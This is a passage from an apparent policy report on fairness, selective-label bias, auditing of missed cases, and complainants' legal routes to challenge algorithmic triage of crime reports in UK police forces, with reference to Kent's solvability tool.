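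But understanding the words does not guarantee equal treatment. *Script Gap* (2025) describes a model that understood a health message in an Indian language but rated its urgency differently depending on the script. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found hidden dialect bias in ten models from several parts of the world, so buying from a supplier in a different country would not avoid it. The bias also depended on the setting, as models favoured formal Nigerian English when assessing tenants but penalised it when assessing neighbours and roommates.

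The closest test to police work is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. It gave eleven models pairs of emergency-call transcripts that differed only in a detail about someone's religion, race or sex, and asked for a priority from 1 to 5. For violence in progress, the detail changed the average priority by 0.015 levels. For ambiguous calls, such as a man loitering or a woman being followed, the average change was 0.207 levels, and in some cases it was a full level or more.

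This is worrying for crime triage because a force most needs a ranking for doubtful reports. However, most of the details described the suspect. The test did not vary the caller's dialect or fluency, and no published police test appears to do so.

### People who do not report online

A force that moves reporting online may lose complainants who have no smartphone, who cannot read the form, or who share a phone with their abuser. Others will not give their details to a website because they fear the police will pass this information to immigration officials. There seem to be no good figures on how many victims are lost this way, and the force cannot get them from its own records.

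*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes two filters that long predate online forms: someone has to report the crime, and the police have to record it. It cites research in Kensington, where middle-class complaints tended to pass both. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. A difficult online form would add another filter before these two.

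Victim surveys can help because they also include crimes that people did not report to the police. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) used an American survey to estimate how many violent crimes were missing from police data. A single force would probably have too few survey responses to do the same for each group. It could still compare the age, disability and first language of people who report online with those of people who ring or visit a station. If older people's reports fell after the online form replaced the telephone line, the force should find out why before counting the fall as a saving.

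### How past effort becomes a low score

Solvability models learn from which cases the police solved, and that depends partly on how hard they tried. Suppose officers could solve 30% of assaults in pubs and 30% of assaults in homeless hostels if they investigated all of them properly. Suppose also that in the past they investigated 80% of the pub cases and 20% of the hostel cases, picked without regard to their prospects, and solved none of the rest. The records would show detection rates of 24% for pubs and 6% for hostels.

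A model trained on those records would rate the pub assaults as four times as likely to be solved as the hostel assaults. With a cut-off at a one-in-eight chance, the force would file every hostel assault unless something else raised its score. The next year's data would show no hostel detections, which would seem to confirm the model's low scores.

Real data rarely separate police effort from the difficulty of a case this cleanly. Police chiefs have committed to attending all home burglaries, and 5.9% of these led to a charge in the year to March 2026, compared with 2.4% of burglaries of unconnected buildings such as sheds. The visits may have caused some of that difference, but homes may also contain more evidence.

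Maps of unsolved crime are also easy to misread. Rowe, writing for LBC, reported that an analysis by The Sun found police had solved no burglaries in a third of neighbourhoods in England and Wales. That could reflect neglect or chance. If police solve 8% of burglaries everywhere, a neighbourhood with 13 burglaries has about a one-in-three chance of having none solved. A model that uses location could still learn to predict that burglaries in some of these places won't be solved.

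A force can reduce the problem by recording what officers did in each case, such as whether they visited or collected footage. Analysts can then compare cases that received similar effort.

### Are people any fairer?

Supporters of triage tools can reply that officers have the same prejudices and apply them less consistently. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call human bias "retail" and algorithmic bias "wholesale". In their example, a biased caseworker affects about 3,000 people a year, while a biased algorithm that 300 caseworkers must use can affect 900,000.

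That comparison assumes that the other 299 caseworkers do not share the bias. If most officers doubt drunk victims, human bias is widespread too, and it is harder to correct because there is no single formula to change.

Studies that compare people and software on the same cases do not consistently favour either. Adensamer and Klausner cite research in which COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, was no fairer or more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gave doctors and language models the same medical triage cases. The models nearly matched the doctors on the original cases, but irrelevant changes to the patient's gender or tone affected the models more. In the Colorado child-protection trial, by contrast, racial gaps in investigation shrank when staff could see a score. No study seems to have had officers and software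 screen the same crime reports and compared their errors by group.

### A test in three steps

A force can test its own tool in three steps. The first is to compare the closure rate for each group, which is the share of that group's reports that are closed. A difference is a reason to look further but does not prove unfairness, because one group may report more crimes with no leads. Equal rates do not prove fairness either.

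The next step is to find out how many of each group's filed reports were missed cases, by fully investigating a random sample. In this invented example, the force has done so for every filed report to keep the numbers simple:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filed | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Solvable reports allocated | 176 | 128 |
| Solvable reports filed (missed cases) | 24 | 72 |
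| Missed cases as a share of filed reports | 4% | 12% |
| Missed cases as a share of solvable reports | 12% | 36% |

The groups have the same closure rate and 200 solvable reports each. But the tool misses three times as many solvable reports in group B, and selects unsolvable group B reports in their place. A manager who looked only at closure rates would not see this difference.

The last step is to find which factors cause the gap. Suppose reviewers identify the main reason for each missed case's low score:

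| Main reason for the low score | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded support for prosecution | 6 | 48 | 42 |
| No named suspect | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Late report | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** | **72** | **48** |

Recorded support accounts for 42 of the 48 extra missed cases. If many people in group B speak little English, the force could ring them again with an independent interpreter before scoring their reports. That would be better than lowering the cut-off for group B, which would leave the bad data in place and could itself be unlawful discrimination.

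The force should run the test on final decisions as well as on the tool's advice, because staff may override the tool more readily for one group than for another. For a tool that ranks reports by danger, the test should count later harm instead of solvable crimes.

### When group data are missing or numbers are small

Many forces could not run this test today. The N8 researchers obtained data from three forces but could do little with it, because the forces had not recorded ethnicity consistently and the samples were small. Forces could ask complainants to give these details voluntarily and store the answers where the scoring software cannot use them. They can start with data they probably already hold, such as age, sex and whether the call needed an interpreter.

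Using AI to fill the gaps is risky. The Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre's *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people* (2026) explains that officers apply vulnerability flags under time pressure and practice varies between people and forces. The researchers had a language model read just under 3,000 incident logs for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model's initial results overstated all four, and the researchers corrected them with human review and statistical adjustment. Guessing a complainant's ethnicity from a name would also produce errors, and many people would object to it.

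The force can run paired tests without group data and before the tool handles a real case. It takes one report, changes only the accent, dialect or name, and checks whether the score changes. But paired tests cannot show whether real complainants from different groups give different answers, so they would not have revealed the problem with recorded support.

Small samples can hide a large gap between groups. If a force investigates 100 filed reports from each group and finds 4 missed cases in one and 12 in the other, the plausible ranges for the true rates are about 1% to 10% and 6% to 20%. These overlap, so the force could not be confident about the size of the gap. With 400 reports from each group and the same rates, the ranges would narrow to about 2% to 6% and 9% to 16%. Forces that use the same tool could pool their results, or one force could combine several years. Until it has a larger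 sample, a force should report the ranges and avoid claiming that it found no bias. It is also possible to claim a bias on too little evidence, as Eticas did with its claim about women without children, which rested on 21 cases.

### The Bridges judgment

British police have a legal duty to look for this kind of bias. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The leading case on police software is *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal considered the use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

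The court agreed, and rejected several defences that a force might also offer for a triage tool:

- **An officer checks the result.** The court said that people make mistakes too, and that the duty concerns what the force finds out about its software.
- **The supplier says the software is fair.** The manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its duty.
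- **It is only a trial.** The duty applies to trials, when it may be even more important to gather information. It also continues after the launch.
- **The figures show no bias.** An officer had examined 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. But he had no data on the people who had walked past without triggering an alert, so he could not compare error rates between groups.

In triage, a force that studies only allocated reports makes much the same mistake, because the missed cases are among the filed ones. South Wales Police had a reason for not checking the other faces, which it deleted almost immediately to protect privacy. A force normally keeps its filed reports, so it would find it harder to argue that it could not check them.

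The Public Law Project's *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision making* concludes more broadly that public bodies cannot escape the duty by choosing not to gather evidence. But the duty requires only reasonable steps, and it governs how a force makes a decision rather than what it decides. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence that the software was in fact biased. Conversely, a force could meet the duty by testing its triage tool thoroughly, finding a gap and giving it serious thought, yet still face a separate claim that the tool discriminates.

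## Finding reports that were wrongly closed

Rereading a closed report does not show a force what an investigation would have found. If no officer collected the pub's footage, the file looks the same whether the footage would have helped somebody recognise the attacker or the camera had missed the attack.

Recording desk closures and full investigations under the same outcome code makes this worse. When a report is closed because the tool predicted that nobody would solve the crime, the records show an unsolved crime, so the prediction looks correct.

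The two kinds of error also harm different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of small loans. A lender finds out which borrowers default, and loses money on them, but it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid, and the harm falls on those applicants. In crime triage, needless allocations use up officers' time, while missed cases harm complainants. The force could measure missed cases, but it therefore has little financial reason to do so.

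### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him, so the known outcomes come from defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release. Kleinberg and others returned to the problem in 2018, when they asked whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions.

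For crime reports, the problem looks like this:

- X is what the force knows about a report, and s(X) is the tool's score.
- A is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and the force allocates the report, and 0 if it files it.
- Y* is 1 if a full investigation would solve the case, and 0 if it would not.
- Y is the outcome in the force's records, and Y = A × Y*.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as a product in the same way. Y is 0 for every filed report that the force does not later reopen, whatever the value of Y*. The force wants to know P(Y* = 1 | A = 0), the chance that a filed report was solvable. Its records give only P(Y* = 1 | A = 1), the chance that an allocated report was solvable.

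A force's recorded results can therefore improve while it misses more cases. In this invented example, the force receives 1,000 reports a year, 200 of them solvable, and raises the cut-off each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated | 500 | 300 | 150 |
| Solved | 160 | 130 | 90 |
| Share of allocated reports solved | 32% | 43% | 60% |
| Accuracy according to the records | 66% | 83% | 94% |
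| Missed cases in the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual missed cases | 40 | 70 | 110 |

In the records, every closed report counts as a correct prediction, so measured accuracy rises as the force closes more reports and would reach 100% if it closed them all.

The same gap affects tests of a proposed replacement. If a new tool would file a report that officers investigated last year, the force can look up whether they solved it, but if the tool would allocate a report that the force filed, there is no outcome to look up. With 300 such reports, the number of extra cases solved could be anything from 0 to 300. The force can therefore use past data to estimate fairly well what a stricter tool would lose, but can learn little about what a more generous one would gain. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this range, though not to a single figure, by using a randomised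 trial in which only some officials see the software's advice.

### What happens when a force retrains the tool

A force that updates its model with recent cases has to decide how to count the filed ones. If it counts them as unsolved, the model learns from its own decisions, as in the example of the hostel assaults. Kent's tool, for instance, advises against automatically allocating a late report that has only a named suspect and a willing victim. The force would then record most such reports as unsolved, and a retrained model would give lateness even more weight. If home cameras began to keep footage for months, making late reports easier to solve, the model would have almost no chance to learn this.

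Leaving the filed cases out is better but does not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained this way estimates only how likely an outcome is among the cases that someone chose to act on. A force would then apply that estimate to cases unlike them.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly this can go with a small example. There are two types of applicant. The first makes up 10% of the population and scores above the cut-off, while the second makes up 90% and scores below it. Every applicant would in fact have a good outcome. If the kind of model they use were trained on everybody, it would give both types the same score. Trained only on the accepted 10%, where every outcome is a success, it predicts success for the first type with as much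 confidence as its settings allow. Because one number controls both scores, it also predicts failure for the other 90% with as much confidence as possible. Real models have more data and more adjustable numbers, but the example shows that the accepted cases may contain nothing that corrects the mistake.

Feedback can also make small differences grow. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and any crime he finds makes another visit more likely. If he finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, he eventually spends practically all his time in the second. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Triage tools start with residents'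 reports, which arrive whatever the force decides, but solvability models are trained on detections, which come mostly from the cases officers worked on.

A force can avoid the loop by not retraining, as Spain does between the ministry's revisions of VioGén. The formula may then go out of date without anyone noticing.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) recommends making decisions partly at random, so that every kind of case has some chance of being accepted. It shows that a strict cut-off learned from the cases an earlier cut-off accepted can stay worse than the best available rule. A police force might give reports just below the cut-off a one-in-five chance of allocation and those far below it a one-in-fifty chance. This would weaken one argument for triage tools, that similar reports get similar treatment.

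Good data on outcomes is easiest to collect before a force starts using the tool. Sharp's pickpocketing model would have cut the thefts sent to a detective by about two-thirds, so British Transport Police would have learned the results of far fewer investigations once it was in use. Sharp proposed a randomised trial to test the model in real operations.

### Kent's random check

Kent Police is unusual in having tested the cases its tool would have recommended closing. McFadzien and Sherman randomly selected 788 non-domestic cases of minor violence and sent all of them for full investigation, regardless of the tool's recommendation.

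| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool recommended allocation** | 19 | 341 | 360 |
| **Tool would have filed** | 3 | 425 | 428 |
| **Total** | 22 | 766 | 788 |

Only three of the 428 low-ranked reports (0.7%) led to a detection. Because there were so few detections, the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.0%.

The tool did not automatically allocate 4,520 reports in its first six months. If 0.7% of them were solvable, about 30 cases were missed, or about 90 at the upper limit of the estimate. The number of wrong closures would be slightly lower, because supervisors allocated some of these reports anyway.

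The three cases were also 14% of all the cases the police solved in the sample, though the plausible range runs from 3% to 35%.

McFadzien and Sherman describe the result as more accurate than the original tests three years earlier. That depends on the measure:

| | First test | Random check |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked reports that police solved | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Solved cases that the tool ranked low | 19% | 14% |
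| High-ranked reports that police solved | 39% | 5% |
| Recommendations that matched the outcome | 78% | 56% |

The fall from 4.0% to 0.7% largely reflects a drop in detections overall. The police solved 15% of all cases in the first test and under 3% in the check, so any group of reports would contain fewer solved cases. The share of solved cases that the tool ranked low hardly changed, given how small the numbers are. The tool still sorts cases well. Filing 428 of the 788 reports at random would have included about 12 of the 22 solvable cases, instead of three.

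The check seems to have tested whether cases were solvable with Kent's normal standard of investigation, because officers solved 5.3% of the cases that the tool recommended for allocation, close to their 5.1% rate in early 2018. It therefore shows that this standard would rarely solve the filed cases. It cannot show whether collecting footage faster, or speaking to a hesitant victim again, would have solved more.

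Kent Police funded the check and McFadzien had helped design the tool, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The result applies only to minor, non-domestic violence in one county and can't be assumed to hold for burglary or stalking.

A victim may also need things other than a detection. The woman whose former colleague slapped her may mostly want him to stay away, and a call from an officer might achieve that without a charge or caution. An investigation can also uncover a more serious offence, connect the case to another victim or lead to help with safety at home. A check that counts only detections would put all of these cases among the 425 correct closures.

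### Other evidence of missed cases

Full investigations are expensive, so a force will want to use information it already has, for example by comparing lenient assessors with strict ones. Suppose the control room hands out reports to assessors at random. One assessor allocates 60 of every 100 for investigation, and the police solve 15. A stricter assessor allocates 40, and the police solve 12. The extra 20 allocations led to three more solved cases, so at least three of every 60 reports the stricter assessor closes could probably have been solved.

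Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. It starts with the cases that the most lenient person accepted, because their outcomes are known. For crime reports, these would be the ones that the most lenient assessor allocated for investigation. An analyst would remove the reports that the tool scored lowest until the remaining share matched the share a stricter assessor would allocate, then compare how many solvable cases the tool and the stricter assessor had kept.

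The comparison is fair only if the assessors receive similar cases and officers investigate them equally well. It also gives no information about reports that even the lenient assessor closed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows when differences between decision-makers are enough to recover the missing outcomes exactly, but calls the necessary assumptions overly strong. A triage tool makes the comparison harder still. McFadzien and colleagues count it as a benefit that their tool removes differences between officers in which cases they allocate, but the comparison depends on those differences.

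Some researchers fill in missing outcomes by trusting experts where they consistently agree. If experienced assessors always close a certain kind of report, the model treats such reports as unsolvable. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests this approach, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a version in simulations based on child-protection hotlines, where it generally does well but has a known failure mode. The approach has a weakness for finding wrongly closed reports, because if every assessor wrongly dismisses assaults in homeless hostels, the method would count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

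Other sources start from something that happened after the closure:

| Source | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reopened on new evidence | Filed cases that police later solved | Leads that nobody followed up, and victims who could not gather evidence themselves |
| Repeat victimisation after filing | People who needed protection, even if the first crime was unsolvable | Victims who moved away, stopped reporting or gave a different name |
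| Death reviews | A detailed account of what each agency knew and did | Almost all non-fatal harm, and how often similar closures ended safely |
| Complaints | Closures that ignored a lead the victim knew about | People who do not complain or do not know what police could have done |
| Inspectors' audits of crime recording | Reported crimes that never became crime records | Crimes that the force recorded properly and then wrongly filed |

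New evidence that reopens a case does not prove that the original decision to close it was wrong. If a suspect's name emerges a month later, the assessor could not have used it. An analyst should separate such cases from those where the victim mentioned the evidence in the first call.

Repeat victimisation is probably the most useful of these sources for a force that already links its records by person. The force should compare filed reports with similar allocated ones, since some people are at high risk whatever the police do. A higher repeat rate after filing would suggest that an officer's visit reduces the risk.

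None of these sources gives the share of filed reports that were wrongly closed. Someone would have to investigate a random sample of crime records to find out, and even that would leave out callers whom the intake software turned away.

### Sizing a random audit

The American tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has long dealt with this problem. It normally audits the returns that look most likely to contain errors. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS also randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year and checks them almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay overall, and it trains one of its main risk scores only on them. In the paper's simulations of different ways to select returns, even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced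 the bias in the overall estimate.

A police force could set up a smaller version like this:

1. Decide what counts as a missed case before drawing the sample. It might be a detection within six months, with a separate count for other benefits, such as a safeguarding referral.
2. Choose the highest miss rate the force would tolerate, and use it to set the sample size.
3. Draw the sample at random on the day the reports would have been filed. An audit of last year's files will find that the footage has gone, and will count too few missed cases.
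4. Mix the sampled reports in with ordinary allocated ones, so that the investigators do not know which the tool ranked low. Otherwise they may put in less effort.
5. Publish the number investigated and the number solved, along with a range for the true rate.

If a share p of filed reports are missed cases, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A force that investigates 300 filed reports and solves none can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero.

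The sample has to be bigger if some missed cases turn up:

| To show that the miss rate is below | If the audit finds none | If it finds one | If it finds three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 reports | 240 | 390 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |

These figures use a one-sided limit, since the force only needs to know how high the rate might be. They show that Kent's 428 reports and three missed cases were enough to rule out a rate of 2% but not 1%.

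A force would be unwise to plan on finding no missed cases. If the true rate is 0.7%, a sample of 300 has an 88% chance of containing at least one. Showing that such a rate is below 1% would typically take about 3,000 investigations, which few forces could justify. Testing whether the rate is below 2% is more realistic, and a force can combine its results over several years as long as the tool stays the same.

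The force can also investigate more of the reports where it expects mistakes, provided that every filed report has some chance of selection. It then gives more weight to missed cases that were less likely to be selected. Suppose a force files 4,500 reports. It investigates half of the 500 nearest the cut-off and finds five missed cases, so each counts as two. It investigates one in 20 of the other 4,000 and finds one, which counts as 20. The estimate is 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30 missed cases, or 0.7% of filed reports. Without the weights, the six missed cases among the 450 reports investigated would give a rate of 1.3%. The drawback is that a single case far below the cut-off accounts for two-thirds of the estimate.

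An experienced detective could first read a larger sample, at a few minutes per report, and mark those with an obvious lead that nobody had followed. The force would then investigate all the marked reports and a few of the rest, chosen at random. This should find more missed cases for the same effort. The force would still need to include the randomly chosen reports because some useful evidence will not be in the file.

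Even a full investigation can fail to solve a solvable crime, so a police audit should treat its miss rate as a minimum. The IRS has the same problem with its random audits, and corrects the results for errors that examiners did not detect. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, this correction nearly doubles the estimate.

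Someone also has to use the results. The US Treasury's inspector for tax administration (TIGTA, 2025) criticised the IRS for not evaluating how well its AI models select tax returns for examination. The IRS agreed that it should use examination results to monitor and improve the models.

A police audit may produce too few detections to retrain a model. Kent could hardly have re-estimated eight weights from 22 solved cases. But the results can still limit how wrong the model might be. Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a range of outcomes that the organisation considers possible for each case nobody acted on, then training the model on the worst outcome in that range. They prove that the resulting error shrinks as the range narrows. Kent had little current evidence about its low-ranked reports before its check. Afterwards, it could put their average detection rate between about 0.1%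 and 2.0%.

### The cost and fairness of investigating at random

Kent's check took about 143 investigations of low-ranked reports to produce one detection, compared with 19 for high-ranked reports. If each investigation took five hours, which is only a guess, the 428 investigations would have used 2,140 hours, a little over one officer's working year. That is a poor use of an officer if judged only by detections, but without the check nobody would know how many of the tool's closures were wrong, and Kent uses the tool to help decide thousands of reports a year.

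An audit takes hours away from other victims' cases, so a force should not seek a more precise estimate than it will use. The audit is hard to justify if no plausible result would change the cut-off.

Investigations also affect the people under suspicion. Critics of random tax audits object that they burden people who have paid the right tax, and an arrest or a police interview can be much worse than an audit. A force can reasonably use a random draw to choose which complaints officers look at, if it was already entitled to investigate them, but officers still need grounds for each arrest beyond the fact that the complaint was drawn.

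Victims who did not want a prosecution need similar care. An officer should ask before taking their case further, and explain that they can say no. But a review that left them all out could miss many wrongly closed reports, because the tool may be most often wrong about people who seemed unwilling in their first call.

Without the audit, neither of two victims with identical reports would have got an investigation. A random draw gives both the same chance of one, although it may seem unfair when only one is selected.

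A danger score needs a different kind of audit, because a force should not withhold help from low-ranked victims to see who gets hurt. It could give a random sample of them a second, longer interview with a specialist who has not seen the first score. If the specialist finds a serious threat that the first assessment missed, the force can protect that victim straight away. If this happens often, it can also correct the questionnaire.

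## Telling complainants and letting them challenge the decision

A suspect usually knows what the police have done, because they have arrested him or asked him in for an interview. He can have a lawyer with him, and if they charge him, a court will hear the case. A complainant whose report the police filed without sending an officer has much less to go on. He may not know whether anyone considered sending one, let alone that software scored his report. To show that the decision was wrong, he has to argue about evidence that nobody collected.

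Suppose the man with the split lip reports to a force that uses Kent's formula. The assessor records his prompt call and his support for a prosecution but overlooks the friend and the camera, although he mentioned both. His report scores 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.5, and the force files it two days later. He wants somebody to watch the footage before the pub records over it.

### Five routes in England and Wales

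Under the Victims' Code, which sets out what victims can expect from the criminal justice system, the police must explain a decision not to investigate to him within five working days, or within one day if he has enhanced rights, for example because he is vulnerable. They must also offer to refer him to a support service. But the Code sets no standard for the explanation and does not mention software. A text message saying that there were no lines of enquiry might well meet the requirement, even if he had given the police two possible lines of enquiry in his report.

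Few victims would know to ask for more. *Most UK crime victims don't know Victims' Code rights* (Jacqueline So, 2026) reports that just 14% of the more than 6,000 people in the Victims' Commissioner's *Victim Survey 2026* (2026) knew of their rights under the Code. A bill before Parliament would give the commissioner powers to scrutinise whether agencies follow the Code, but her *The Victims Commissioner for England and Wales response to the Victims Code* (2026) called this "unenforceable" without national data. A breach of the Code also does not by itself give a victim a claim in court.

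The police Victims' Right to Review lets a victim ask for a second look at a decision not to prosecute, but only if the police have identified a suspect and interviewed them under caution. Surrey Police's *Police Victim Right to Review (PVRR) Policy* sets out this condition, and Wiltshire PCC, the office of that county's elected police commissioner, lists investigations "filed 'at source'" among the cases outside the scheme. The man therefore cannot use it. The woman whose former colleague slapped her could not have used it either if she had hesitated about going to court and the police had filed her report without speaking to him.

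The government consulted on a new Code in 2026, but its draft kept the interview condition and pointed victims with ineligible cases to the complaints process. In May, a minister told MPs that the government was still considering nearly 200 responses, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims Code* (2026).

Anyone dissatisfied with a force's service can complain, so the complainant can object that the assessor ignored the friend and the camera. If he is unhappy with the force's answer, he can ask for a review, usually by the local police and crime commissioner. The commissioner can recommend that the force put things right but cannot order it to investigate. The complainant could also point out that every chief constable has signed a covenant requiring staff not to accept AI outputs uncritically (Katz, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from a government whip to another peer). A complaint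 is probably most useful if it quickly reaches somebody willing to reopen the report.

He can also ask the force for the personal data it holds about him. The reply should show what the assessor recorded, and so reveal the omission. It may also include the score, which Kent's software stores, if the score counts as information about him and not just about the case. The request only helps if the force has kept the data. Adensamer and Klausner note that when a system does not store the result of a fingerprint match, a person has no record to correct, and the same would be true of a discarded score. The police do not have to explain in their reply how the software works. He could ask for the formula under freedom of information law, but the force may refuse if disclosure would harm law enforcement.

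Correcting the record may not help him much. Adding the camera and the friend would raise his score from 0.06 to 0.15, and the software would still advise filing the report. His real dispute is with the rule that nobody is sent to watch the footage until the attacker's name is known.

A court could examine that rule through judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully. Courts give the police wide discretion over what to investigate, and if he won, the court would usually order the force to take the decision again. In *ex parte Blackburn* (1968), however, Lord Denning suggested that a court could countermand a chief constable's directive not to prosecute anyone for stealing goods worth less than £100. Public bodies must also be willing to consider exceptions to their policies, so a force that treats its cut-off as binding may be acting unlawfully. Hardly anyone would go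 to court over a split lip, and a claim for damages is realistic only after much more serious violence. A campaign group might still challenge the cut-off on behalf of many victims, much as Edward Bridges challenged facial recognition.

Most of these routes are slower than the pub's camera system:

| Route | Time involved | Best realistic result for him |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation under the Code | 5 working days | He learns the stated reason |
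| Victims' Right to Review | Not available | None |
| Complaint | No fixed time for the force's answer; 28 days to ask for a review of it | The force looks at the report again |
| Request for his data | Usually one month | He sees what the assessor recorded |
| Judicial review | He must apply promptly, and within three months | The force has to decide again |

The complainant's best option may be to ring back straight away and ask for someone to look at the footage. But to do that he needs to know that the assessor missed it, and nobody is required to tell him.

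People may be worse off if routing software sends them to the council, because there may be no filed report to complain about. Callers to the 101 system can at least reject the system's interpretation of their call.

### British law on automated decisions

Most police work with personal data falls under Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, not the UK GDPR, as Katz's letter points out. Part 3 used to be stricter. Section 49, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), banned the police from taking a "significant decision" solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. When the law allowed such a decision, the *Data Protection Act 2018* as originally enacted required the police to notify the person in writing, who then had a month to respond.

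The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those rules with sections 50A to 50D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The police may now take significant decisions by software alone, as long as they have safeguards that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them get a human to intervene;
- let them contest it.

Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, ethnicity or sex life, are still banned unless the person has given explicit consent or the law requires or authorises the decision. The ban would probably apply if a force had software file reports of sexual offences or use mental health markers in its scores.

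To benefit from any of this, a complainant has to show that the decision was "significant", meaning that it had an adverse legal effect on him or a similarly significant adverse effect. An arrest clearly counts. A low danger score that leaves a threatened woman without patrols should count too. The case of the man outside the pub is less clear, because he has lost only the chance of an investigation. The Act lets ministers settle the question by specifying in regulations which kinds of decision count.

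Existing guidance seems to be written for decisions about suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, tells police in *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are rare in law enforcement and unlikely to have many operational implications. That may be true of arrests, but software now advises on thousands of reports that the police then file. Adensamer and Klausner's examples of decisions that software must not make alone are an identity check and a search, which also seem to concern suspects.

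The new law also lets a force withhold all four safeguards if this is necessary, for example, to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime. The force must then itself reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This could help more complainants than the safeguards would, because they don't need to know their rights to benefit. But a complainant who is told nothing cannot check that anyone reconsidered the decision.

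### When staff almost always agree

The other condition is that the decision was "based solely on automated processing", which the Act defines as having no meaningful human involvement. The Act does not specify how often police would have to accept a system's recommendations before those recommendations count as automated decisions.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains the same phrase. The reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the software or merely typing in the data does not count as involvement.

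The point about typing matters for a tool like Kent's, which bases its recommendation on an assessor's answers. Entering those answers would not make the decision hers if she files the report only because the software advised it. She is probably meaningfully involved if she has read the report and would allocate it when she saw a good reason, even if she agrees with the software 95% of the time. A court would learn less from how often she agrees than from how long she spends on each report, what happens when she overrides the tool, and whether her managers discourage overrides.

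Calling a tool "advisory" does not prove that a person makes the decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, many employers said their software only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned consumer credit under the GDPR, and British courts do not have to follow it. On the same reasoning, though, a police force could not avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an assessor sign off each score.

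Under the test, a man may have a right to contest the decision if nobody reads his report, but not if an assessor reads it and makes a bad decision. A force that improves its human review therefore no longer has a legal duty to tell complainants about the software. This makes sense if the aim is to stop machines from deciding alone, but it does little for someone who wants a wrong decision corrected.

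Forces also lack up-to-date guidance. The ICO's guidance for police still described the old law in July 2026, although Katz had said in February that a new version was due in the spring.

### The European rules

EU countries have a similar law for their police. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, in force through national legislation, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Like the British rules, it does not help a complainant if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision.

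Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would cover more cases, because it also applies when a human makes the decision using AI output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. People can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

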